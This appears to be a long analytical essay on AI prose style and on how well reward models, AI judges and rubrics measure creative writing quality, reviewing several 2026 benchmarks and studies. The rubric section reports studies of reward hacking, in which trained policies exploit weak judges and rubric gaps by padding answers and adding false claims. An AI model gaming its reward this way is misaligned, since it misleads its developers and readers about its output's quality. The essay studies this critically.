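The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a small model drop optional words, but not that the same pressure made larger models write about circular conversations. The main evidence that training on mathematics and code matters comes from the Olmo models. The changes under translation grew from the base version to the instruction-trained version, and grew again in the version trained to reason. But those versions differ in more than their training on checkable problems. The idea is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing large models that differ only in this part of their training.

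Brevity also doesn't explain all of the new style. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a lesson from DAIR.AI Academy, quotes Anthropic's own instruction against "mannered prose", in which a model writes "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying". Both phrases are four words long, so the metaphor must have some other cause. Perhaps raters or AI judges found such phrases lively.

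Developers seem able to reduce this similarity, whatever its cause. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the difference was clear in eight of those. Graphite also found less mannered prose in Opus 5.5, though it used Opus 5 as the judge. Anthropic may have trained for plainer writing or improved it by accident, and neither result shows which.

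### Are readers just tired of it?

In July 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued instead that the prose is adequate and that readers are tired of seeing it so often.

A newspaper columnist might use a favourite phrase once a week, but someone who reads 40 AI-written messages a day will see a phrase twice a day if one message in 20 contains it. OpenAI makes a similar point about the goblins in its models' writing, saying that a single one "could be harmless, even charming". The name Elara is also fine until a character called Elara vanishes in three stories in a row.

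Some of the evidence on quality fits this explanation too. Ordinary readers often prefer AI passages when they see only a few and don't know the source. In the imitation experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the trained writers may have preferred human excerpts partly because they had read more AI text and recognised its patterns. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI excerpts, possibly because the writing was better or because it was less familiar.

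There is also evidence against the overexposure explanation. The research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so the explanation works only if readers have passed the point where more repetition starts to annoy them. Overexposure also doesn't explain why people would need a translator for Claudish, because someone can be sick of a phrase and still understand it.

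But Clark and colleagues counted constructions and didn't test any readers. They used earlier research on similar constructions to infer that the text was harder to understand. People may also find the style easier to read as they get used to it, but only up to the limits of working memory (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*).

The two explanations predict different effects of exposure, so an experiment could distinguish them. Researchers could randomly assign people to spend two weeks reading either many texts from one model or the same number by different human authors. Everyone would then read new passages by that model, along with plain rewrites of the same content, without knowing which was which. Random assignment matters because people who already use chatbots a lot may differ from others in many ways.

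| Measure | If readers are tired of the style | If the prose is hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding among people new to the style | As good as with the plain rewrite | Worse than with the plain rewrite |
| Liking after two weeks of exposure | Falls | May stay the same or rise |
| Reading speed after two weeks of exposure | Little change | May improve with practice |

Both explanations could be partly right, and they suggest different remedies. Plainer sentences would make the writing easier to read, but readers would still tire of a model that wrote the same plain sentences for everybody. Training also contributes to readers' fatigue, because it makes a model return to the same few metaphors.

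Ordinary preference data can hardly record that fatigue with repetition. If both answers in a pair mention a river, the river can't affect the rater's choice. If only one does, the rater may not have seen a river in any other answer that day, and so has no reason to be tired of it.

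## How well do reward models and AI judges recognise creative quality?

When copy-editors and language models labelled texts as slop, the editors barely agreed with one another, so their labels weren't a reliable standard for judging the models. Comparing two texts is easier and closer to what a reward model does in training. Researchers take pairs with a recorded winner and count how often the reward model scores the winner higher, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

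In published tests on creative writing, the accuracy of reward models and AI judges ranges from worse than guessing to above 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how the researchers decided which text was better.

### Pairs scored by trained readers

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which tries to separate taste from error-spotting. A reward model can often pick the better of two ordinary answers because the worse one contains a mistake, so the researchers tried to leave out such pairs. They had 20 models respond to requests in 51 categories, from martial-arts fiction to eulogies. Software removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The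 researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better and the scores were at least a point apart. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

Four reward models that return only a score averaged 52.7% across two languages, while the best generative reward model, which reasons in writing before its verdict, reached 81.8% in one language. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative quality may require such reasoning, but this compares an average with a single best result, and the full results are less clear-cut.

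| Reward model | Verdict | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | Score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | After reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | After reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | After reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

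The three reasoning models average 64.6%. In English, two of them did no better than RM-Mistral-7B, which scored well above chance. Reasoning also can't explain the 25-point gap between two of the 7B models, since both are reasoning models. One of the score-only models, AceMath, comes from a mathematics project. Its English results match Skywork-Gemma's to the decimal in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

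The researchers also tested 14 AI judges, which averaged about 54%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no special reasoning mode, got 68.7%. The best reward model's success may therefore come more from its particular training than from reasoning in general.

The pairs are also less closely matched in length than the benchmark's description suggests. The winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A reward model's bias towards long or short texts could therefore raise or lower its accuracy.

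Ying and colleagues also stress that models do well in some genres and badly in others. AceMath, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. The reported percentages imply that there were only about 11 pairs of Chinese poems, so AceMath got two right. Random guessing on 11 pairs would give a split at least that uneven about one time in 15.

### Votes on Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from a Reddit forum where members write stories in response to prompts and other members vote on them. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. Each story needed at least ten votes, and the winner had to lead by at least a quarter of its own votes. Winners were longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the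 researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced.

These filters made a large difference. Small reward models trained without the filter for posting time levelled off at about 65% on the test pairs. Those trained without the length filter reached about 70% and mostly picked the longer story.

The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the 2,480 test pairs. Two much smaller reward models, one that returned a score and one that answered A or B, reached 78% after training on 43,827 older pairs. When the researchers trained a model to explain its choice before answering, accuracy fell to 72%, although *Beyond Correctness* suggests it should have risen. That model had learned to reason by imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1, which may not be a good way to learn.

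Fein and colleagues note that votes depend on humour, social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation as well as quality. The filter for posting time deals with only part of this, because a popular author can post late and still win. Voters also don't have to compare the two stories, or even open both. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a punchline. In one winner of about 50 words, a singer's concert turns out to be taking place in her shower. It is a good joke, but a model that learns to look for such endings may not recognise a good story without one.

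They also tested their score-only reward model on new stories, which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote for 40 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model selected the best and worst of 64 stories. People preferred the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64, though it is unclear how often the people agreed with one another.

The same reward model scored close to chance (47% to 54%) on four of the five sets of writing comparisons that Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled, and 67% on the fifth. The drop could be due to the unfamiliar kind of text, since those sets contain mostly AI-written text and edited drafts, or to the different judges.

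### One story out of four

The StoryRMB benchmark, from *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,133 sets of four stories. A reward model has to give the best story in each set its highest score, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The researchers chose the best stories in three ways.

| Sets | Which story counts as best |
|---|---|
| 509 | A human-written Reddit story, after annotators confirmed that it beat three AI stories |
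| 394 | The AI story that four AI judges together rated highest, after annotators checked the ranking |
| 230 | The AI story that people ranked first, because the AI judges disagreed |

GPT-4o did best among existing models, at 66.3%. The best score-only reward model reached 49.7%, and several fell below chance, one of them to 14.9%. Xia and colleagues found that existing models did much worse on the 509 sets with a human-written winner. A reward model that always preferred AI stories and picked among them at random would get none of those sets right and a quarter of the other 624, or 13.8% overall. A score near 15% may therefore come mostly from a preference for AI prose.

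That preference is a mistake only if the labels are right. The annotators had to confirm that the human story was best, so they presumably knew which one it was, and people rate text lower when they think AI wrote it. The researchers dropped 91 sets in which the annotators were unsure, and the annotators apparently never firmly chose an AI story. That is surprising, because ordinary readers often prefer AI stories when they don't know the source.

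Another weakness of the AI-only sets is that the AI judges' ranking stood where annotators couldn't decide, so a model can score well partly by matching those judges. One common method of scoring stories with an AI judge picked the recorded winner in 94% of the AI-only sets, but only 54% of the sets that included a human story.

Xia and colleagues' own reward model reached 75.0% accuracy on StoryRMB after training on about 100,000 pairs of stories. In about 30,000 of these pairs, the rejected story was a human one that a model had deliberately damaged, for instance by ruining its ending. An early version of the reward model, trained to prefer human continuations of a story to AI-written ones, scored below 30%, possibly because it had learned to spot superficial signs of human writing.

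The final version may still have this fault to some extent. It tends to choose stories whose sentence lengths vary even more than in the benchmark's own winners. Varied sentence lengths are common in human prose, and the reward model may treat them as a sign of quality.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

It would be natural to conclude from these results that models are best at WritingPreferenceBench (81.8%), then LitBench (78%), then StoryRMB (66.3% before special training). But picking one story out of four is harder than picking one out of two. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough conversion. If the best story is ahead of each of the others by a gap g, a judge that chooses in proportion to exp(score) picks it with probability

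exp(g) / (exp(g) + 3)

This equals 66.3% when exp(g) is about 5.9. Between two stories, the same gap gives 5.9 / 6.9, or about 86%. After this conversion, GPT-4o's result on StoryRMB is higher than the other two. The conversion is approximate because the three losing stories in a set are rarely equally good.

Even after conversion, the numbers would measure agreement with different people about different texts. If voters chose the better-written story in 80% of pairs and a weaker but funnier one in the rest, a perfect judge of writing would score 80% on LitBench, and a model that had learned what the voters find funny could score higher. Judging how good 78% is would require knowing how often careful readers agree with the votes, which LitBench doesn't report.

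The pairs also differ in difficulty. In WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs, winners average 2.9 on the annotators' scale and losers 1.6, the difference between publishable writing and writing that is formulaic or merely competent. Nobody has measured the quality gap between LitBench's stories on the same scale.

### Newer judges and the order of the texts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which tests more recent judges. Its creative-writing part is a sample of WritingPreferenceBench, apparently 263 pairs, which allows a rough comparison with earlier results. There is little sign that newer models do better. Eight judges averaged about 58%, and the best, a version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before answering, reached 63.9%. GPT-5.2 got 52.7%, which is not clearly better than guessing on so few pairs.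 Giving the judges written criteria made almost no difference.

Part of the trouble is that many judges were swayed by the order of the two texts. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge switched to the other text. A judge that switches is right in one order and wrong in the other, so these pairs contribute exactly 50% to its accuracy. If f is the share of pairs on which it switches and c is its accuracy on the rest,

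accuracy = f/2 + (1 − f)c

Solving for c shows how good the stable verdicts were, assuming that no judge declared a tie or failed to answer.

| Judge | Accuracy | Switched with the order | Accuracy of stable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |

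Kimi-K2.6 gave consistent verdicts, but they were often wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on most pairs, yet its stable verdicts were the most accurate in the table. A developer could ask it twice and discard the pairs on which its verdict changes. In this sample, that would leave only about 100 pairs, and the 72% accuracy on them has a margin of error of about nine points.

These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Developers already use fairly recent models to judge writing. *POLARIS* (2026), a project that trains small models to write long stories, uses Gemini 3 Flash to supply the reward and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for most of the grading. Using different models for training and grading reduces the risk that the trained model merely learns the grader's tastes, though it helps less if the models share those tastes.

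### Do trained judges prefer predictable prose?

Training makes a model's own writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing, an AI judge would reward the same fault in other models' work. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of small open models with a public copy from each stage of training. Every copy wrote stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, with each pair shown in both orders.

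The researchers measured each story's average surprise per token under a base model, then fitted

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

where p is the probability that the judge picks a given story. If b is negative, the judge prefers predictable stories, and if c is positive, it prefers long ones.

The trained models wrote more predictable stories than their base models. Per token, the stories were 7% to 9% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. The models' judgments hardly changed, though. When they judged which of two stories was better, the estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point in every trained model. The test used only ten prompts, so the data can't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most in surprise.

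Training had a larger effect on how the models responded to story length and order. After training, Zephyr was about 12 percentage points more likely to call a story better if it was twice as long as its rival, while OLMo-2 was about 11 points less likely to. When asked which story was more creative, both model families came to favour longer stories. Their creativity judgements also became more dependent on the order of the stories, especially OLMo-2's.

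A judge's verdict can depend on the wording of the question. As a basic test of competence, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. Both base models usually picked the real story as more creative, but every trained judge failed the test. One Zephyr judge picked the scrambled copy as more creative 87% of the time, yet when asked which text was better, it picked the real story 88% of the time. The researchers suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual". Larger models may not make this mistake, but it is a reason to check the wording of the question before blaming a low score on a judge's taste.

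A preference for predictable stories wouldn't always be a fault. The researchers tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality by making the model choose words more randomly and by selecting the most surprising of its ordinary stories. Several of the resulting stories contradicted themselves. In a blind reading of eight pairs, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six.

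### Accurate judges that train worse writers

During training, a judge has to compare new texts from the policy rather than a fixed set. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs with the quality of the writing models it trains.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs from LitBench to serve as the "gold" judge in place of people. It agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 more pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those labels. Some of the smaller judges learned by imitation to answer only A or B. Others reasoned in writing before answering, and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts that matched the labels.

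The researchers then used each judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner. At regular intervals, the gold judge compared the policies' stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts to Elo ratings. These are Bradley–Terry scores on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

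Reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on the fixed pairs at every size. Training raised the accuracy of the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only side | Implied share of wins | Clearly different from zero |
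|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | 45% | No |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 66% | Yes |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | 56% | No |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 70% | Yes |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 69% | Yes |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | 56% | No |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 82% | Yes |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 85% | Yes |

The ranking can reverse because accuracy doesn't reflect whether a judge's mistakes have something in common. Let Δ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one, compared with the starting model. The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ) for a correct verdict and −log σ(−βΔ) for a wrong one, so training on a wrong verdict lowers Δ, which favours the worse story. These effects largely cancel out if the judge's mistakes are unrelated, but they add up if the mistakes all favour the same feature.

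For example, suppose that in 200 of 1,000 pairs, just one of the two stories opens with a dream, and that story is the better one in half of those pairs. One judge always picks the dream story in those pairs and makes no other mistakes, so it is 90% accurate. Another makes random mistakes on a fifth of all pairs, so it is 80% accurate. Training with the more accurate judge teaches the policy to open with a dream whenever it can. The less accurate judge picks the dream story in about 100 of the 200 pairs, so training with it doesn't teach the policy to prefer dreams.

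The ratings over time are consistent with something like this. In one run with a reasoning judge, the judge rated the policy higher and higher while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. On average, policies lost 130 points between their peak and the end of training with reasoning judges, and 60 with answer-only judges. In a separate test, a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better-rated policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. But the researchers couldn't match individual verdicts to individual stories, so they don't know which mistakes caused the lower ratings.

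The results also don't show that reasoning itself was to blame, because the two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in how they answered. Training method matters a great deal. A 4B judge taught to imitate a larger model's reasoning reached only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% from reinforcement learning. This may be why explanations copied from GPT-4.1 hurt accuracy in LitBench.

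A more serious limitation is that no people compared the policies' stories. The gold judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by imitation, so the answer-only judges may share its quirks, and their policies may have learned to get better judgments from it in ways that readers wouldn't notice or like. Another, larger Qwen3 model compared stories from two of the settings and chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference.

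Another reason for doubt is that, with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak rating began with the same line. The gold judge couldn't penalise this repetition because it compared only two stories at a time. The study is good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor way to choose a judge for training, but only weak evidence that readers would prefer the answer-only policies' stories.

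### House style in image models

Reward models for images can also make one group's taste a generator's default style. The LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network trained on people's ratings of pictures, scores an image without seeing the request. If someone asks for a blurry phone snapshot, it will tend to score a sharp, dramatic landscape higher. LAION used it to select attractive images from its huge web collection, and early versions of Stable Diffusion trained on that selection, so the predictor influenced a generator before anyone used it as a reward. PickScore (2023) learned from choices that users of a web app made between generated images, and HPSv3 (2025) learned from over a million comparisons that also cover real photographs. Both can penalise an image for ignoring the request, but they still learn the average choice of their raters. A generator trained hard against such a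 score tends to drift towards the same polished look for very different requests, just as a writing policy can drift towards one opening line.

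## How much of taste can be written down as rules?

A reward model trained on preferences can pick up habits that nobody asked for, such as favouring the same polished look in every picture. A developer who wants more control can write a rubric for each request and have an AI judge decide which criteria an output meets. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

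Here sᵢ is 1 if the output meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a key is the special case with a single criterion. For example, the rubric for 17 times 24 needs only the criterion "the answer is 408". A rubric for a eulogy needs more criteria, and it isn't obvious that any list would be long enough.

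### A rubric for a short story

Suppose someone asks for a very short story about two sisters clearing out their late mother's house, and a developer writes five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opens in the middle of a scene | 1 |
| Includes at least three sensory details | 2 |
| Gives the main character a want and an obstacle | 3 |
| Uses dialogue to show conflict | 2 |
| Ends by giving an earlier detail a new meaning | 2 |

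A model could meet all five with this: "'You always take the best things,' said Ruth, lifting the blue teapot. The kitchen smelled of lavender, the floor was cold and a clock ticked. Anna wanted that teapot more than anything. 'Mum promised it to me!' she cried. As they fought, the lid fell off, and inside was a note in their mother's handwriting: 'Share.' It had never been about the teapot."

The story scores 1.0, but it is bad. Its details would fit any kitchen, and the note settles the quarrel before the reader has any reason to care about it. A better story might have the sisters wrap china all afternoon without speaking, but it would score at most 0.8 because it has no dialogue. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes about seven (exp(0.2 / 0.1)) teapot stories for each story without dialogue.

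The developer could add a criterion against stating the moral, but the teapot story would still be weak without its last sentence. A broader criterion, such as "the ending feels earned", would rule out more bad stories. But the judge would have to decide what "earned" means, so the result would again depend on the judge's taste.

### What rubric training gained, and how policies gamed it

Training a model with rubrics can work better than training it with a judge's single overall rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* reported relative gains of up to about 30% from this approach on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. But HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, so it can't reveal faults the physicians didn't list. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which training on both checkable problems and rubric-graded questions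 worked better than training on either alone.

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its model Kimi K2 compare its own answers using rubrics, and kept improving the model's judgement with tasks with checkable answers. Some criteria were general, such as clarity and relevance. Others prohibited known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer was good. Moonshot warned that its rubrics might favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions.

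A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies the two separately. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models rechecked the verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the judge newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel models.

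With GPT-4o-mini, the share of apparent new progress that was false rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was to pass an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, a judge might pass an answer that gives only a drug's dose when the criterion also requires the main side effect.

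The weaker judge's scores kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, so a developer watching only that judge would have had no warning. On HealthBench, the policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This probability stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

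A better judge didn't make up for gaps in the rubric. The panel of three judges compared answers from the medical policy before and after it was trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

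The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention, but can't realistically list every way to pad an answer or mislead a reader. The policy's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, each setting had only one training run, and only AI judges compared the answers. But AI judges often prefer longer answers, so their preference for the shorter original answers is harder to dismiss.

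Newer work tries to make rubrics harder to game. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the policy can't tune its answers to a fixed list, but this can't add a criterion the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training, which works only if a person or model can put the missing criterion into words.

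### Programs, written criteria and a trained model

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of people's preferences can be put into words. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgements, and has 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: code, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements come from records of choices people had already made, not from ratings requested for the study. They include which papers a conference accepted, which articles editors put on a homepage and which stories Reddit users upvoted.

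The total of 317 million judgements is less impressive because about 219 million of them are reactions to some 46,000 news tweets, and another 76 million are upvotes on jokes.

For each task, the researchers built three predictors of which texts succeeded:

- **Programs only.** These run fixed checks, such as whether a code change passes its tests or how a story is divided into paragraphs.
- **Programs plus written criteria.** An AI judge also scores each text on criteria in plain words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud.
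- **The full model.** This is a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on the texts and their outcomes. It can learn a pattern without anyone having to describe it. The researchers also trained a version that sees the criteria scores, and used whichever did better.

AUROC measures how well each method predicts success, as the chance that it ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one. The verifiability gap is the improvement that written criteria add to programs, and it reflects preference that people can state but a program can't check. The articulability gap is the further improvement that the full model adds to both.

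For story upvotes on Reddit, the programs scored 0.609, the written criteria raised this to 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792. Guessing scores 0.5, so the full model beat guessing by 0.292 and the criteria beat it by 0.165. The criteria therefore captured 57% (0.165 / 0.292) of the preference that the full model could predict, and the programs alone captured 37%. Readers may care about much more than the full model could predict.

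### Results by field

Spangher and colleagues have a usable full model for 28 tasks. The table shows how much of the predictable preference the criteria captured, calculated from the published AUROCs.

| Field | Tasks | Average | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 | 89% | 72% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 88% | 74% | 95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85% | 88% |
| Journalism | 4 | 85% | 68% | 95% |
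| Humour | 5 | 83% | 68% | 96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 67% | 27% | 100% |
| Peer review | 3 | 61% | 58% | 64% |

The paper groups humour with fiction and peer review as fields where people can articulate only 61% to 85% of preference, but elsewhere it calls humour highly articulable. Both descriptions fit humour's average of 83%, which is just under 85% and far above the figure for fiction.

For humour, programs capture only about a third of what the written criteria capture. Misdirection followed by a reveal and how likely people are to share the joke were among the strongest criteria. "Shareable" is easy to write down, but applying it requires knowing what people like to share. Criteria count as articulable here even when they rely on a lot of unstated knowledge.

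Even in mathematics, testing whether answers are correct is a poor way to predict which one people will choose. On a question-and-answer site, programs that tested correctness had an AUROC of at most 0.55 (0.5 is chance) for predicting which answer the asker would accept. Criteria such as whether the argument was brief, clear and missing no steps predicted this better. Presumably most of the competing answers were correct, so askers chose between them for other reasons.

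The average for fiction depends heavily on one odd task, predicting which posts moderators removed from four Reddit forums. One forum is for horror stories, one is for discussing books, and two are about *Game of Thrones* and the novels behind it. The criteria captured only 27% of the predictable preference on this task, probably because the forums have different rules. On the books forum alone, the criteria reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.606 when the researchers pooled all four. Without this task, the average for fiction would be 77%.

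The 100% for fiction is just as doubtful. It comes from predicting which stories made an annual list of the best very short fiction, where the full model did no better than the criteria. The full model may have had too little to learn from, since there were only 1,568 stories. The Reddit upvote data covers far more stories and still shows a large gap between the full model and the criteria, so it is better evidence about fiction.

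Gaps were usually larger for popular votes than for editors' selections, and they tended to grow as more people took part in a decision. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group. A simpler explanation is that editors have to defend their choices, so they may prefer work whose merits they can state.

### Estimating the criteria nobody found

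A gap might only mean that the researchers hadn't thought of the right criteria, so they used four automatic methods to find more. In one, they showed a language model successful and unsuccessful texts and asked it what set them apart. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from eight to 144 raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the score was levelling off at about 0.668.

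To estimate what a longer search would add, the researchers borrowed a method from ecology. If half the species in a biologist's latest catch are new to her, many others probably remain, whereas a catch of familiar species suggests that few do. The estimated limit on the missing value is

G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the AUROC gained in the last round of searching and μ is the share of that round's proposals that nobody had proposed before. If 40% of the proposals were new and they added 0.003, a longer search should add at most 0.003 × 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.002.

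The formula assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first. The researchers tested the formula by pretending that past searches had stopped early, and the later gains stayed within its limit at all 30 stopping points they tried. A search could still miss a rare but important criterion. For five tasks, the estimated limit was above 0.05, which is too large to ignore. Two of these are peer-review tasks: predicting how often papers get cited and which ones a conference picks for special presentation.

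### What choosing by stated criteria loses

The full model was better than the criteria at picking the text people preferred. In 16 tasks, the researchers had each predictor choose a winner from groups of competing texts, such as several stories for one prompt. The full model agreed with people more often than the criteria did in 13 of the tasks, and its advantage for stories was 6.1 percentage points. When the two predictors chose different stories, readers had favoured the full model's choice about 1.5 times as often as the criteria's.

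The researchers then had three language models write stories for the same prompts under six kinds of instruction, and used both predictors to rank these stories together with human ones. The story ranked highest by the full model averaged about the 70th percentile on the written criteria, but the story ranked highest by the written criteria averaged only about the 60th percentile on the full model. A random pick would average the 50th. Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by the written criteria loses the unstated part of preference, while selecting with the full model keeps more of the stated part.

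For a prompt about a necromancer, the story that scored highest on the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with perfect marks for rising tension and payoff. The full model gave its highest score to a first-person confession with no dialogue. Each story came around tenth out of 22 in the other ranking. Across all 7,236 generated stories, the criteria favoured tension, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

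This is suggestive, but no people judged the generated stories, and the researchers didn't train a policy with either predictor. Their explanation for the difference between 60 and 70 is also incomplete. They argue that the full model can take the criteria into account, while the criteria leave out the unstated part. But if the two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution, the two percentiles would be equal however much the criteria left out, because correlation is symmetric. Something else must contribute, perhaps that many stories met the criteria about equally well.

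### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown this. They define the gap as whatever the full model learns that the criteria don't reproduce, then try to rule out more ordinary explanations. Improving the wording of the criteria added at most 0.05 to the AUROC, changing the judge made a difference of at most 0.031, and more complex ways of combining the scores didn't help.

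Better judges and criteria might still narrow the gap. In one test on mathematics answers, the criteria yielded almost twice as much information about people's choices with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge as with a small Mistral one. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might name something that the automatic searches missed. But more rules don't always help. The paper cites research in which food-safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A better full model would widen the gap, and the model was still improving on stories as the researchers gave it more data.

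A more serious worry is that the full model may use features that predict success but have nothing to do with quality. The researchers listed such features and removed their influence from the model's scores. For story upvotes, the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, which would raise the articulable share from 57% to about 70% but leave a clear gap between the criteria and the full model. For acceptance at ICLR, the machine-learning conference, it fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the criteria's 0.668.

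The features listed for ICLR, which include fashionable vocabulary and unidiomatic English, together predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.690, better than the criteria for quality did. A bias against papers by non-native speakers is easy to state, but it was missing from the criteria because it isn't a merit. Some of the gap in prediction may therefore come from preferences that people could state but wouldn't defend.

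After this correction, the full model still beat the criteria in only three of 13 tasks: story upvotes, citations, and whether a government agency agreed with a public comment. The researchers consider the other ten uninformative because the correction also removes real quality, for example if longer stories tend to be better. That is fair, but it means those ten tasks don't confirm a gap in taste either. All three peer-review results are in doubt, two because the search for criteria was unfinished and one because of this correction.

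Votes and other existing signals are also imperfect measures of quality. Citations partly measure attention, and a project's maintainers may reject a good code change because they have other priorities. The full model doesn't have access to a Reddit author's reputation, but it can learn that horror does well on a forum, which reflects the audience's favourite subject more than the writer's skill.

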